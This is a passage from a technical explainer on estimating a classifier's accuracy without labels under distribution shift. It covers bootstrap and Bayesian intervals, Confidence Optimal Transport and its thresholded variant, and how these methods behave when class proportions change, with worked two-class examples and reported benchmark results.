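where b_A and b_B are the scores for cases labelled A and B. The solution is b_A = 0.969 and b_B = 0.585. Averaging these scores gives 0.750 on target 1 and 0.900 on target 2 without estimating any proportions. The order of the scores is the reverse of the classifier's confidence, which is higher for label B. A larger share of B labels is a sign that B has become common, and B is the class that the classifier often gets wrong.

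When the score meets this condition, the second term averages to zero within each class, so errors in the class weights make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Lee and colleagues first estimate the weights and then use them to find the score with the smallest variance.

With only two possible outputs, there is only one valid score, so the standard error stays at 0.0235. With more detailed outputs, more than one score is valid, and the developer can choose the most precise. The finer version of the classifier, introduced in the discussion of EM, splits the cases labelled A into a group with confidence 0.92 and a group with confidence 0.52. The best scores for target 1 are then about 1.18 for the first group, 0.37 for the second, and 0.77 for cases labelled B. (A score can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) The standard error falls to about 0.017, the same gain as doubling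 all the data. Most of the improvement comes from depending less on the measured recall of B. In practice the developer must estimate the scores too, and some of this gain could disappear when there are many classes and few labels.

### Bootstrap intervals

The delta method needs a formula for each estimator, and it can fail when samples are small or the confusion matrix is nearly singular. The bootstrap requires only the ability to rerun the estimator:

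1. Draw new samples of the same sizes, with replacement, from the labelled source cases of each class and from the target cases.
2. Repeat the whole calculation, including the estimate of the class proportions.
3. Do this many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The source cases need to be resampled as well as the target cases. On target 1, resampling only the target cases would give a standard error of 0.006 instead of 0.0235, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true accuracy only about 38% of the time.

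Volpi and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals for O-LEAP and DoC on two-class datasets, using samples of 500 test cases and 500 repetitions. Coverage was rather low for both methods. O-LEAP's intervals tended to be narrower than DoC's but contained the true accuracy less often. They describe resampling the test samples. If they kept the validation data fixed, the intervals left out the error in the measured recalls, which may help explain the low coverage.

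A better estimator also shortens the interval. In *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), Tasche simulated 90% intervals for class proportions with 500 target cases, a true share of 20% and unlimited source data. When the classes were well separated, the average interval was 8.5 percentage points long with adjusted classify and count and 7.4 with maximum likelihood. When the classes overlapped more, the averages were 19.1 and 15.1. Across all the methods in these two settings, the intervals contained the true share in 89% to 96% of runs.

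Tasche also concludes in *Confidence Intervals for Class Prevalences under Prior Probability Shift* that users need no special intervals for the class proportions of their particular sample, as opposed to those of the population. This conclusion does not hold for accuracy. On target 1, the standard error is 0.0235 for accuracy in the population but 0.029 for accuracy on the 1,000 sampled cases. If the classifier happens to label more B cases correctly than usual, accuracy on the sample rises, but so does the share labelled B. BBSE then estimates a larger share of B, which lowers the accuracy estimate.

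### Bayesian intervals

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes bootstrap intervals as a popular choice for class proportions and Bayesian analysis as an alternative. In Ziegler and Czyż's method, the user starts with a prior distribution for the target proportions and for the rates at which each class receives each label. The method then updates both together, using the counts in the source confusion matrix and those of predicted labels on the target. The model needs only these counts, so once they have been computed, the rest of the calculation takes no longer with a million inputs than with a thousand.

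The result is a large set of random draws, each with one plausible set of proportions and recalls. Recall reweighting turns each draw into a plausible accuracy, and the middle 95% of these accuracies form an interval. The interval accounts for error in the recalls and for the link between overestimated recalls and underestimated proportions. It also stays between 0 and 1.

The interval still depends on the label-shift assumption and, in small samples, on the prior. Ziegler and Czyż simulated the method with 1,000 labelled cases, 500 unlabelled cases and five classes. They compared only single best estimates, because the competing methods produced no intervals, so the simulations do not show how often the Bayesian intervals contain the true value.

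Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, propose three methods that estimate accuracy and measure the estimate's uncertainty. Two use surrogate quantifiers and the third is Bayesian. In tests on several datasets, the methods were competitive with strong alternatives, and one frequently gave the best balance between accurate estimates and good intervals. That is encouraging after the low coverage in their 2025 experiments, but a good balance does not guarantee that a 95% interval contains the true accuracy 95% of the time. A developer can check this by resampling held-out labelled source data to known new class proportions and counting how often the intervals contain the true accuracy.

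## How do optimal-transport estimators predict a classifier's error?

The corrections described so far assume label shift. Optimal-transport estimators instead assume that the target has the same class proportions as the source. If the classifier's predictions on the target have different proportions, the estimators count the difference as errors.

Optimal-transport estimators suit cases like Target 3 because its classes are still even. BBSE treats the missing B labels there as the result of a shortage of B cases, so it estimates an error of 0.137 when the true error is 0.275.

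### Moving a mass at the lowest cost

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another as cheaply as possible. Suppose that depot 1 holds 7 tonnes of sand and depot 2 holds 3, and that two building sites need 5 tonnes each. The costs per tonne are:

| | To site X | To site Y |
|---|---|---|
| From depot 1 | 2 | 8 |
| From depot 2 | 9 | 1 |

A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each depot to each site. It must empty both depots and give each site exactly 5 tonnes. Depot 2 can supply site Y cheaply but has only 3 tonnes, so depot 1 has to send the other 2. The cheapest plan costs 5 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 29, or 2.9 per tonne. Sending one tonne from depot 2 to site X instead would force depot 1 to send another tonne to site Y, raising the total by 14.

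In general, let P_ij be the amount moved from i to j and C_ij the cost per unit. The optimal plan minimises the total cost, Σ P_ij C_ij. The rows of P must add up to the supplies and the columns to the demands. When the total mass is 1 and the cost is a distance, the minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two arrangements.

### Confidence Optimal Transport

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, estimate a classifier's error as a transport cost. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), works as follows:

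1. Run the classifier on n target inputs and keep the softmax vector for each.
2. Make a stock of n labels in the source proportions. Write each as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for its own class and 0 for every other. With two classes, label A is (1, 0) and label B is (0, 1).
3. Set the cost of giving a label to a softmax vector as the largest difference between the two in any coordinate.
4. Find the cheapest plan that gives every softmax vector a label and uses up the stock.
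5. Report the average cost as the estimated error.

Because there are as many labels as vectors, a cheapest plan always exists that gives each target case one whole label.

The cost in step 3 simplifies to 1 − f_j, where j is the label and f_j is the softmax output for j. The difference in coordinate j is 1 − f_j, and the differences in the other coordinates are the other outputs, which add up to 1 − f_j, so none of them can be larger. COT therefore assigns a fixed number of each label so that the average output for the assigned label is as high as possible, and its error estimate is one minus that average. With two classes, this only requires sorting the cases by their output for B and giving label B to those at the top.

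*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used half the Manhattan distance. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates, which here equals 2(1 − f_j). Half of it is therefore the same cost, 1 − f_j, and both versions give the same estimate.

For target 3, the costs are:

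| | Share of cases | Cost of label A | Cost of label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the classifier labels A | 0.725 | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| Cases the classifier labels B | 0.275 | 0.933 | 0.067 |

Half of the stock is A and half is B. The cheapest plan gives label B to all the cases that the classifier labels B. It still has B labels left for 22.5% of the target, and these must go to cases that the classifier labels A. The estimated error is

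0.500 × 0.240 + 0.225 × 0.760 + 0.275 × 0.067 = 0.309.

The average-confidence estimate of the error is 0.192. The true error is 0.275, so this estimate is 8.3 percentage points too low, while COT's estimate is 3.4 points too high.

### Average confidence as the shortest distance

Average confidence also corresponds to a transport cost. Suppose the labels available for matching are the classifier's own predictions instead of labels in the source proportions. Each softmax vector can then be matched to the class with its largest output, at a cost of one minus its confidence. No label has a lower cost for that vector, so the minimum average cost is one minus the average confidence.

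With any other set of labels, some vectors may have to be matched to a label with a smaller output, which raises the cost. COT's estimated error is therefore never lower than the estimate from average confidence. Lu and colleagues prove both results and conclude that average confidence is very optimistic, because it measures the distance to the nearest of all possible sets of labels.

With two classes, the difference between the estimates comes from the cases that COT relabels. Giving the other label to a case with confidence c raises its cost from 1 − c to c, an increase of 2c − 1. This increase is smallest for the least confident cases, so the optimal plan always relabels them first. In target 3, COT relabels 22.5% of all cases, each with confidence 0.76, which adds 0.225 × 0.52 = 0.117 to the estimate of 0.192.

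### What the label counts prove

Let d be the total variation distance between the predicted-label distribution and the true class proportions. Lu and colleagues call this distance pseudo-label shift. In target 3, the classifier labels 27.5% of cases B, but 50% are B, so d is 0.225.

The true error can't be less than d. If 50% of cases are B and the classifier labels only 27.5% B, it must have mislabelled at least 22.5% of all cases. The actual error is higher, at 27.5%, because the classifier also mislabels a few A cases as B, which brings its share of B labels closer to 50%.

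COT's estimate can't be less than half of d. Any plan must give at least a share d of the cases a label that differs from the classifier's prediction. The output for such a label is at most 0.5, since a higher output would have made that label the prediction, so each of these cases adds at least 0.5 to the total that COT averages over all cases. The bound relies only on softmax outputs being positive and adding up to one, so it holds however badly calibrated the classifier is. Average confidence has no such bound, and would give an estimated error of zero for a network that labelled every case A with complete certainty.

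Lu and colleagues also show that the factor of one half is the best possible. COT comes arbitrarily close to d/2 if the network is certain about most cases and almost undecided about those that have to change label. The true error is at least d, so an estimate near d/2 is too low. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the same bounds in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* and write that a reliable estimate should, as far as possible, not fall below d. A user who trusts the assumption of unchanged proportions can follow this advice by calculating d from the counts of predicted labels and raising any lower estimate to d.

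### How much depends on unchanged proportions

These estimates depend on knowing the true class proportions. Suppose B had really fallen to 34.6% of cases, while the classifier still labelled 70% of B correctly. Its outputs would be exactly the same as in target 3, so COT would again estimate an error of 0.309, but the true error would be 0.137. BBSE would be right in that case. The user can't tell from the outputs which assumption to use, and so needs outside knowledge, such as how the target cases were collected.

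Lu and colleagues argue that some assumption about the target proportions is unavoidable and that theirs fits most natural shifts in real datasets. The second claim seems too optimistic for medicine, where proportions can differ between hospitals as much as they did in the appendicitis study. The assumption is more plausible when the same cases appear under new conditions, such as when a factory replaces the camera on an unchanged production line.

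### When the correction is too large or too small

Even when the proportions are unchanged, COT's accuracy depends on how confident the classifier is about the cases that change label. The next table gives the estimated error on target 3 for the example's original classifier and the two variants from the discussion of EM. All three assign the same labels, but one variant has doubled raw scores, and the other is finer, splitting the cases labelled A into groups with confidence 0.92 and 0.52. For the finer variant, the calculation assumes that B cases labelled A fall into the two groups in the same ratio as on the source.

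| Version | Average confidence | COT | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | 0.309 | 0.275 |
| Doubled scores | 0.067 | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Finer outputs | 0.208 | 0.217 | 0.275 |

Doubling the scores lowers the error estimate from average confidence by 12.5 points but COT's by only about 6. Overconfidence reduces the amount COT adds to its estimate for keeping a predicted label, but increases the extra amount it adds for changing one. If the classifier were completely certain of every label, average confidence would give an error of zero and COT would give d, which is 0.225.

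With the finer outputs, COT adds less than one point because all the cases it relabels can come from the group with confidence 0.52, where changing a label raises the transport cost by only 0.04. The estimate of 0.217 is below d, so the label count alone would be slightly better here.

The 2023 papers differ on how much calibration matters. The first version by Lu and colleagues calls it necessary because COT will underestimate the error of an overconfident model. The later paper emphasises that COT is robust to miscalibration. The table supports a middle position, since overconfidence still lowers COT's error estimate, but by much less. Both papers apply temperature scaling on source data before COT.

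COT can also be wrong when the classifier is calibrated. The original classifier is calibrated on the source, but COT estimates its error there at 0.240 when the true error is 0.175. The classifier labels only 37.5% of source cases B when half are B, and this difference raises COT's estimate even though the data haven't shifted. Developers can check for this problem by running COT on held-out source data, where they know the true error.

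Conversely, COT can underestimate the error when mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that the classifier mislabels 30% of A as B and 30% of B as A, with a confidence of 0.95 throughout. Its predicted labels are still evenly split, so no case has to change label. COT then estimates an error of 0.05, the same as average confidence does, although the true error is 0.30. It can correct overconfidence only when the mistakes change how many cases get each label.

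### Thresholding the costs

Lu and colleagues propose a second estimator, COT with Thresholding (COTT), which counts high costs instead of averaging all costs. The idea comes from average thresholded confidence (ATC). The developer runs COT on labelled source data and chooses a threshold so that the share of costs at or above it equals the classifier's error on that data. The estimated error on the target is the share of target costs at or above the same threshold.

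For example, suppose that the classifier gets two of ten source cases wrong. The invented costs below are in order of size.

| | Costs | Average (COT) | Share at or above 0.50 (COTT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Target | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.50, two of the ten source costs are at or above the threshold, matching the two mistakes. Five of the target costs reach the threshold, so COTT estimates an error of 0.50. COT estimates 0.34 because the five lower costs reduce the average.

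Lu and colleagues justify the threshold mainly by its robustness to outliers, since one very high cost affects an average but not a count. This can't explain much in a large sample, because every cost lies between 0 and 1, so a single case among 1,000 can change the average by at most 0.001. A better explanation is their finding, in the appendix, that many costs stay near zero even when the network performs very badly, which keeps the average low. Thresholding gave larger and more accurate estimates when the remaining costs were widely spread. The threshold also makes COTT match the known error on the source, which COT need not do.

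In the two-class example, every source cost is 0.067, 0.24 or 0.76, so no threshold gives exactly the source error of 17.5%. The closest threshold counts only the costs of 0.76, which make up 12.5% of the source and 22.5% of target 3, so COTT estimates an error of 22.5% on target 3. If COTT also counts a random tenth of the cases with cost 0.24, it matches the source error exactly and estimates 27.5% on target 3. That estimate is correct only because the classifier still mislabels the same share of A cases as before.

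### Batches and small samples

With more than two classes, the time needed to find the optimal transport plan grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Lu and colleagues report that 10,000 inputs take about ten seconds. By cubic scaling, 50,000 would take about 20 minutes. They therefore draw random batches of at most 10,000 inputs, estimate the error for each batch and average the results. Five batches of 10,000 would take less than a minute.

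Batches can't be too small, because the classes in a small random sample rarely occur in exactly the source proportions, and COT counts these chance differences as possible mistakes. For example, if 100 classes are equally common, a random sample of 100 cases would miss about 37 of them. COT would still assign one label to each missing class, so it would estimate an error of about 37% even for a perfect classifier that is certain of every label. The estimate would fall to about 12% with 1,000 cases and 4% with 10,000. This is an extreme case, since a less certain classifier has some cases whose labels COT can change without adding much to the estimate.

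Lu and colleagues varied the sample size in their first paper and found a similar pattern. COT did badly with only one or two cases per class and worked best with an average of at least ten per class. With 1,000 or more cases, it beat ATC, which was insensitive to the sample size.

### The experiments of 2023

The first paper tested COT on artificially corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using three network designs. On CIFAR-10, the mean absolute error of the estimates was 9.2 percentage points for average confidence, 4.6 for ATC and 1.8 for COT. COT's error also varied the least across designs. For VGG11, an older design, ATC's error was 6.9 points and COT's was 1.9.

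The second paper by Lu and colleagues covered more kinds of shift, including some in text. They trained each network on source data, applied temperature scaling, and compared the estimates with the true error on each target. Some tests used 19 types of image corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Others used new subpopulations. For instance, a network might learn "dog" from golden retrievers and then have to recognise huskies. Nonliving-26, a dataset of this kind, has 26 broad classes of objects. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. Instead of confidence, ATC here uses negative entropy, which measures how concentrated the whole softmax vector is.

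| Dataset and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.1 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 10.83 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 5.97 | 3.15 | 5.41 | 3.33 |
| Entity-30, new subpopulations | 27.57 | 8.57 | 15.11 | 5.94 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.8 | 10.46 |
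| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |

COT had a lower error than average confidence on every dataset. Its results against ATC were mixed, and it was clearly worse on the new subpopulations of Entity-30. COTT was the most accurate of the four on most of these tests, but its error of 10.46 on Nonliving-26 is still large and varied by about 3 points between training runs. Some of COTT's lead depends on which version of ATC it is compared with. On corrupted ImageNet, ATC with ordinary confidence had an error of 1.59, close to COTT's 1.42.

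Lu and colleagues also measured d on corrupted CIFAR images and found that average confidence was least accurate where d was largest, while COT's error was only weakly related to d. This supports their explanation of why COT helps, but CIFAR's source and target classes occur in the same proportions, so COT was using correct class proportions, which average confidence and ATC don't use. On CivilComments, a set of online comments whose class proportions do change, COTT's error was 4.68, compared with 1.54 for average confidence.

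### Later evaluations

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent gains. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also from 2023, tested COT on 11 image datasets with several training methods. The mean absolute error was 6.9 points for COT, 6.7 for ATC and 10.6 for average confidence, excluding networks trained to make source and target data look alike. For those networks, COT had a slightly lower error than ATC, at 8.1 points against 8.4.

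The same tests show that COT often underestimates the error. In the first group, its predicted error was at least as high as the true error in only 25.6% of cases, compared with 12.2% for average confidence and 30.0% for ATC. COT is guaranteed never to predict less error than average confidence does, but that prediction can itself be much too low. A user who needs a safe upper limit on the error would have to add a margin or use another method.

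*MANO* (2024) compared COT with ten older methods and a new one, also called MANO, which summarises the network's normalised outputs with a matrix norm. The table gives R² averaged over three network designs. R² measures how closely a method's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the true results, with 1 meaning a perfect line.

| Dataset and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | MANO |
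|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Nonliving-26, subpopulations | 0.849 | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.977 |
| PACS, new image styles | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| DomainNet, new image styles | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.894 | 0.899 |

COT was close behind MANO on all four and far ahead of average confidence and ATC on new image styles, such as sketches after training on photographs. But R² does not measure whether an estimate is correct, since a method that always reported half the true error would score a perfect 1. These results are therefore good evidence that COT distinguishes easier targets from harder ones, but weaker evidence that its error estimates are accurate.

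The strongest recent results come from radar. Zang and colleagues tested estimators they call POT and TPOT, which have the same formulas as COT and COTT. They trained eight detectors to distinguish the echoes of objects at sea, such as buoys and ships, from those of waves. They trained each detector on one hourly recording and estimated its error on each of the other 70. They assumed the class proportions stayed about the same while the sea conditions changed.

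| Number of classes | Average confidence | ATC | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 28.79 | 4.67 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 29.09 | 7.94 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.41 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

These figures are balanced mean absolute errors in percentage points. Zang and colleagues grouped the recordings by true error rate, averaged the estimation error within each group, and then averaged the groups. This gives recordings on which the detector failed badly as much weight as the easier ones, even if there are few of them. The gap between the methods would probably be smaller in a plain average. But an operator most needs to find the detectors that fail badly, and average confidence and ATC often missed them.

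The gain is much larger than in most of the image tests, and the two-class arithmetic may explain why. If rough seas make an overconfident detector mistake one class for the other but rarely the reverse, then d accounts for nearly all of the error. With more classes, more of the mistakes can cancel in the label counts, which may be one reason the estimates became less accurate.

COTT has had less independent testing than COT. The 2023 error-bounds study and *MANO* both included COT but not COTT, so the radar study is the main later test of the thresholded version. Both methods have also received little attention in comparisons that change the class proportions. Moreo, who tested accuracy estimators under both covariate shift and label shift in 2025, used ATC, DoC and LEAP as reference methods, but not COT.

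## What happens to optimal-transport estimates when the true class proportions have changed?

On target 2, COT estimates an error of 0.375 when the true error is 0.100. B makes up only 20% of cases there, and the classifier labels 18% of cases B, which is nearly the right share. But COT still has to give out as many B labels as A labels. After giving B to every case that the classifier labels B, it has enough B labels left for another 32% of the target, and these go to cases that the classifier labels A:

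0.50 × 0.240 + 0.32 × 0.760 + 0.18 × 0.067 = 0.375.

Only 6% of the cases in target 2 are B cases that the classifier labels A. At least 26 of the 32 percentage points are therefore correct predictions of A that COT has to match with B labels. Average confidence estimates the error at 0.209, which is also too high but much closer to the true error.

On target 1, COT estimates an error of 0.202, and the true error is 0.250. This is better than the 0.141 from average confidence, but only by accident. The classifier labels just 57% of cases B, when 80% are B. COT assumes that half are B, so it moves 7% of cases from B to A, which is the wrong direction. This move still adds to the estimated error, which brings an estimate that was too low closer to the true value.

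The table shows the estimated error for other mixes under pure label shift.

| True share of B | True error | Average confidence | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.231 | 0.465 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.240 |
| 60% | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| 80% | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.202 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.119 | 0.292 |

COT's error estimate is lowest, at 0.153, when class B makes up about 69% of cases, because the classifier then labels exactly half of all cases B. The true error at that mix is 0.223.

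If a classifier labels every example correctly and with complete certainty, its error is zero on every target, but COT would estimate an error of 0.30 on both target 1 and target 2. The whole estimate would come from the label shift, because 0.30 is the total variation distance between the source and target class proportions.

### A bound on one side only

When the proportions are unchanged, COT's estimate is at least d/2, where d is the distance between the predicted-label distribution and the true class proportions. Lu and colleagues extend this bound to targets whose proportions have changed:

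COT's estimate ≥ d/2 − TV(p, q),

where TV(p, q) is the total variation distance between the source and target proportions. The proof uses the triangle inequality. Moving the softmax vectors to the source labels, and then moving those to the true target labels, can't cost less than moving the vectors to the target labels directly. The direct route costs at least d/2, and the second leg of the detour costs TV(p, q).

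The bound is positive only if TV(p, q) is less than d/2. Since the true error is at least d, the bound can't rule out an estimated error of zero for a classifier with a true error of 20% once the proportions have shifted by ten percentage points. On target 1, d is 0.23 and the shift is 0.30, so the bound is −0.185, which is uninformative because an estimated error can't be negative.

The corollary also subtracts more than necessary. By the same argument as for unchanged proportions, COT's estimate is at least half the distance between the predicted-label distribution and the source proportions. This bound is never less than d/2 − TV(p, q)/2, and a user can compute it without knowing the target proportions. On target 1 it is 0.035, which is correct but not very useful.

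These bounds limit how far COT can underestimate the error, but not how far it can overestimate it, which is the problem on target 2. The triangle inequality does show that using the source proportions instead of the true ones can raise COT's estimate by at most TV(p, q), and the perfect classifier reaches that limit. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no upper bound on COT's estimate, but write that overestimation was not a common problem in their experiments. Most of their datasets had the same class proportions in source and target, so this kind of overestimation had little chance to appear.

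### Tests on data with changed proportions

On CivilComments, where the class proportions change, COT's error was 1.23 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for average confidence, 2.30 for ATC and 4.68 for COTT. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's overestimates to label shift. Label shift can't be the whole explanation, because COT uses the same transport plan and was more accurate than average confidence.

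COTT's threshold probably magnifies the effect. With two classes, relabeling a case with confidence 0.6 raises its cost from 0.4 to 0.6. This adds only 0.2 to COT's total, but COTT counts a whole extra mistake if the threshold lies between the two costs. COT relabels the least confident cases first, so many of the relabeled cases may cross the threshold.

Lu and colleagues also tested what they call mild label shift, drawing new target proportions at random around the original ones. The table compares some of the results with those for unchanged proportions, giving mean absolute errors in percentage points. The ATC results use negative entropy.

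| Dataset and shift | ATC, unchanged | ATC, mild shift | COT, unchanged | COT, mild shift | COTT, unchanged | COTT, mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 3.37 | 3.13 | 2.17 | 2.76 | 1.70 | 4.00 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.63 | 6.76 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.24 | 3.03 | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Entity-30, new subpopulations | 8.57 | 13.21 | 15.11 | 13.96 | 5.94 | 7.07 |
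| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 16.56 | 16.08 | 17.80 | 15.66 | 10.46 | 8.71 |

Under mild shift, COTT had the lowest error of eight estimators in 10 of 13 tests, and COT had the lowest in two more. But on corrupted CIFAR-10, COTT's error more than doubled and became larger than ATC's. COT's error rose much less, as expected from the explanation above.

The two sets of results need to be compared with some caution. On one version of Entity-13, the error of average confidence fell from 19.6 to 15.5 points, even though that method doesn't use class proportions. Differences between training runs or resampled images probably contributed. The test is decent evidence that COT and COTT tolerate small changes in proportions, but it didn't include changes as large as those in targets 1 and 2.

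Other estimators that reward evenly spread predictions have a similar weakness. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) proposes the nuclear norm of the softmax outputs, which is larger when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. In its tests on corrupted ImageNet, the nuclear norm still worked well when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one. When the ratio was 0.2 or lower, ATC was more stable. The paper suggests comparing predictions with the expected class proportions instead of equal ones, possibly using label-shift estimation, but leaves this to future work. Its 2025 successor, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, still defines COT with equal class proportions as the reference.

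### Supplying the new proportions

The obvious fix for COT is to replace the source proportions with the target's. The next table shows the results using BBSE's estimated proportions, which are exact on targets 1 and 2 but wrong on target 3. All figures are error rates.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.275 |
| COT, source proportions | 0.202 | 0.375 | 0.309 |
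| COT, BBSE's proportions | 0.261 | 0.219 | 0.229 |
| COT, BBSE's proportions and corrected outputs | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.187 |
| Recall reweighting, BBSE's proportions | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Even with the exact proportions, COT's estimate on target 2 is more than twice the true error, because the softmax outputs are still calibrated for the source. On target 2, only 7% of the cases labelled A are misclassified, but COT counts 0.24 of an error for each one that keeps its label. On target 1, COT overestimates the error for cases labelled B and underestimates it for those labelled A, and the two mistakes nearly cancel.

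Correcting the outputs with the class weights, as EM does, lowers the estimate on target 2 to 0.117. With corrected outputs, COT estimates the error of the labels in its own plan, not of the classifier's labels. On target 2 the plan still relabels 2% of cases from A to B, and most of those are truly A, which explains the remaining gap. On target 1 the plan relabels 23% of cases from A to B, which makes its labels more accurate than the classifier's, so COT's estimate of 0.223 is too low.

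A user who has the right proportions doesn't need a transport plan, because recall reweighting already gives the exact error on both targets.

### The circularity of estimated proportions

On target 3, where the source proportions are correct, the repair makes COT's estimate worse. The estimate is 4.6 points too low with BBSE's proportions, and 8.8 points too low when the outputs are corrected as well.

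BBSE assumes label shift, so it attributes the missing B labels to a shortage of B cases. This removes the discrepancy that COT would have used to detect the new mistakes. EM has the same problem because it also assumes label shift. A user has reason to trust the estimated proportions only if they trust that assumption, in which case they can use recall reweighting instead.

Replacing the source proportions with counts of the classifier's predicted labels avoids the label-shift assumption, but COT's estimate is then the same as that of average confidence, so using COT gains nothing over it.

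Proportions from an outside source would avoid the circularity. For example, a public health agency might know how common a disease is in a region without knowing which patients in a dataset have it. Supplying the true proportions restores the guarantee that COT's estimate is at least d/2, although the outputs may still be miscalibrated. Labelling a random sample of the target would also reveal the proportions, but the same labels could be used to measure accuracy directly.

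### OTTER: changing the predictions instead

Transport with specified class proportions has a more natural use in improving predictions. Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OTTER*, apply it to zero-shot models, which sort inputs into classes without training on labelled examples of the task. These models tend to favour classes that were common in the data on which developers first trained them. OTTER works as follows:

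1. Specify the share of cases that should receive each label.
2. Set the cost of giving a label to a case as the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that label.
3. Find the cheapest transport plan that matches the specified shares.
4. Give each case the label to which the plan sends most of its mass.

In one example of OTTER, a model gives two cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for class 2, so it would label both 2. If the user specifies equal class proportions, OTTER assigns the 0.6 case to class 1. With two classes, OTTER and COT produce the same labels when given the same proportions, because both rank cases by the model's output for one class. OTTER returns these labels, while COT reports their transport cost.

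Shin and colleagues state a theorem that OTTER makes the best possible predictions under label shift if the model is calibrated on the source and the user specifies the true target proportions. This seems too strong, because the best predictions don't have to match the true class proportions. On target 1, the best classifier labels every case B and is 80% accurate. OTTER has to label 20% of cases A, so it is 77.7% accurate, compared with 75% for the original labels. On target 2, OTTER lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.3%.

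OTTER often improved accuracy when Shin and colleagues supplied the true proportions, with average gains of 4.8 points on 17 image datasets and 15.5 points on four text datasets. They also tried proportions that BBSE estimated using ten labelled examples per class. The table gives the accuracy in percent for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original predictions | OTTER, true proportions | OTTER, BBSE's proportions |
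|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 87.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT-Pet | 83.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 |
| SUN397 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 25.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.0 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CivilComments | 48.4 | 81.4 | 55.8 |

When OTTER used the class proportions estimated by BBSE, it made the zero-shot predictions worse on 13 of the 17 image datasets but better on all four text datasets. The image datasets mostly have many more classes, and ten examples per class are too few to estimate a large confusion matrix well. The failures therefore probably come more from sampling error than from a violation of label shift.

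### Estimating proportions when the inputs change too

A violation of label shift is a more likely explanation for the results in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026), which used transport to copy cell-type labels from one kind of genetic measurement to another, and object labels between images in different styles. By default, each class can supply only as much mass as its source proportion. When a class was rare in the source but more common in the target, the plan assigned many of its target cases to the largest source class, often with high confidence.

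They then replaced the source proportions with various estimates. The table gives the share of target cases that received the correct label.

| Class proportions used | Cells | Object images |
|---|---|---|
| Source proportions | 0.393 | 0.437 |
| Equal proportions | 0.557 | 0.448 |
| BBSE | 0.451 | 0.486 |
| EM | 0.409 | 0.510 |
| JCPOT | 0.595 | 0.537 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.518 |
| True target proportions | 0.718 | 0.606 |

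On the cell data, BBSE and EM achieved less than a fifth of the gain from using the true proportions, and assuming equal proportions worked better than either. Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues attribute this to the label-shift assumption, since the new measurement process changes how cells of the same type appear in the data. Estimates from JCPOT, which uses optimal transport, and from the nearest labelled source cases did better on both datasets. Both methods allow the inputs within a class to change, but source and target cases of that class must still be somewhat similar.

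Two earlier methods also use transport to help estimate the proportions. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) separates the target data into groups, estimates the size of each group, and uses transport to match the groups to the source classes. *Open Set Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport* (2020) treats the class proportions as unknowns in the transport problem.

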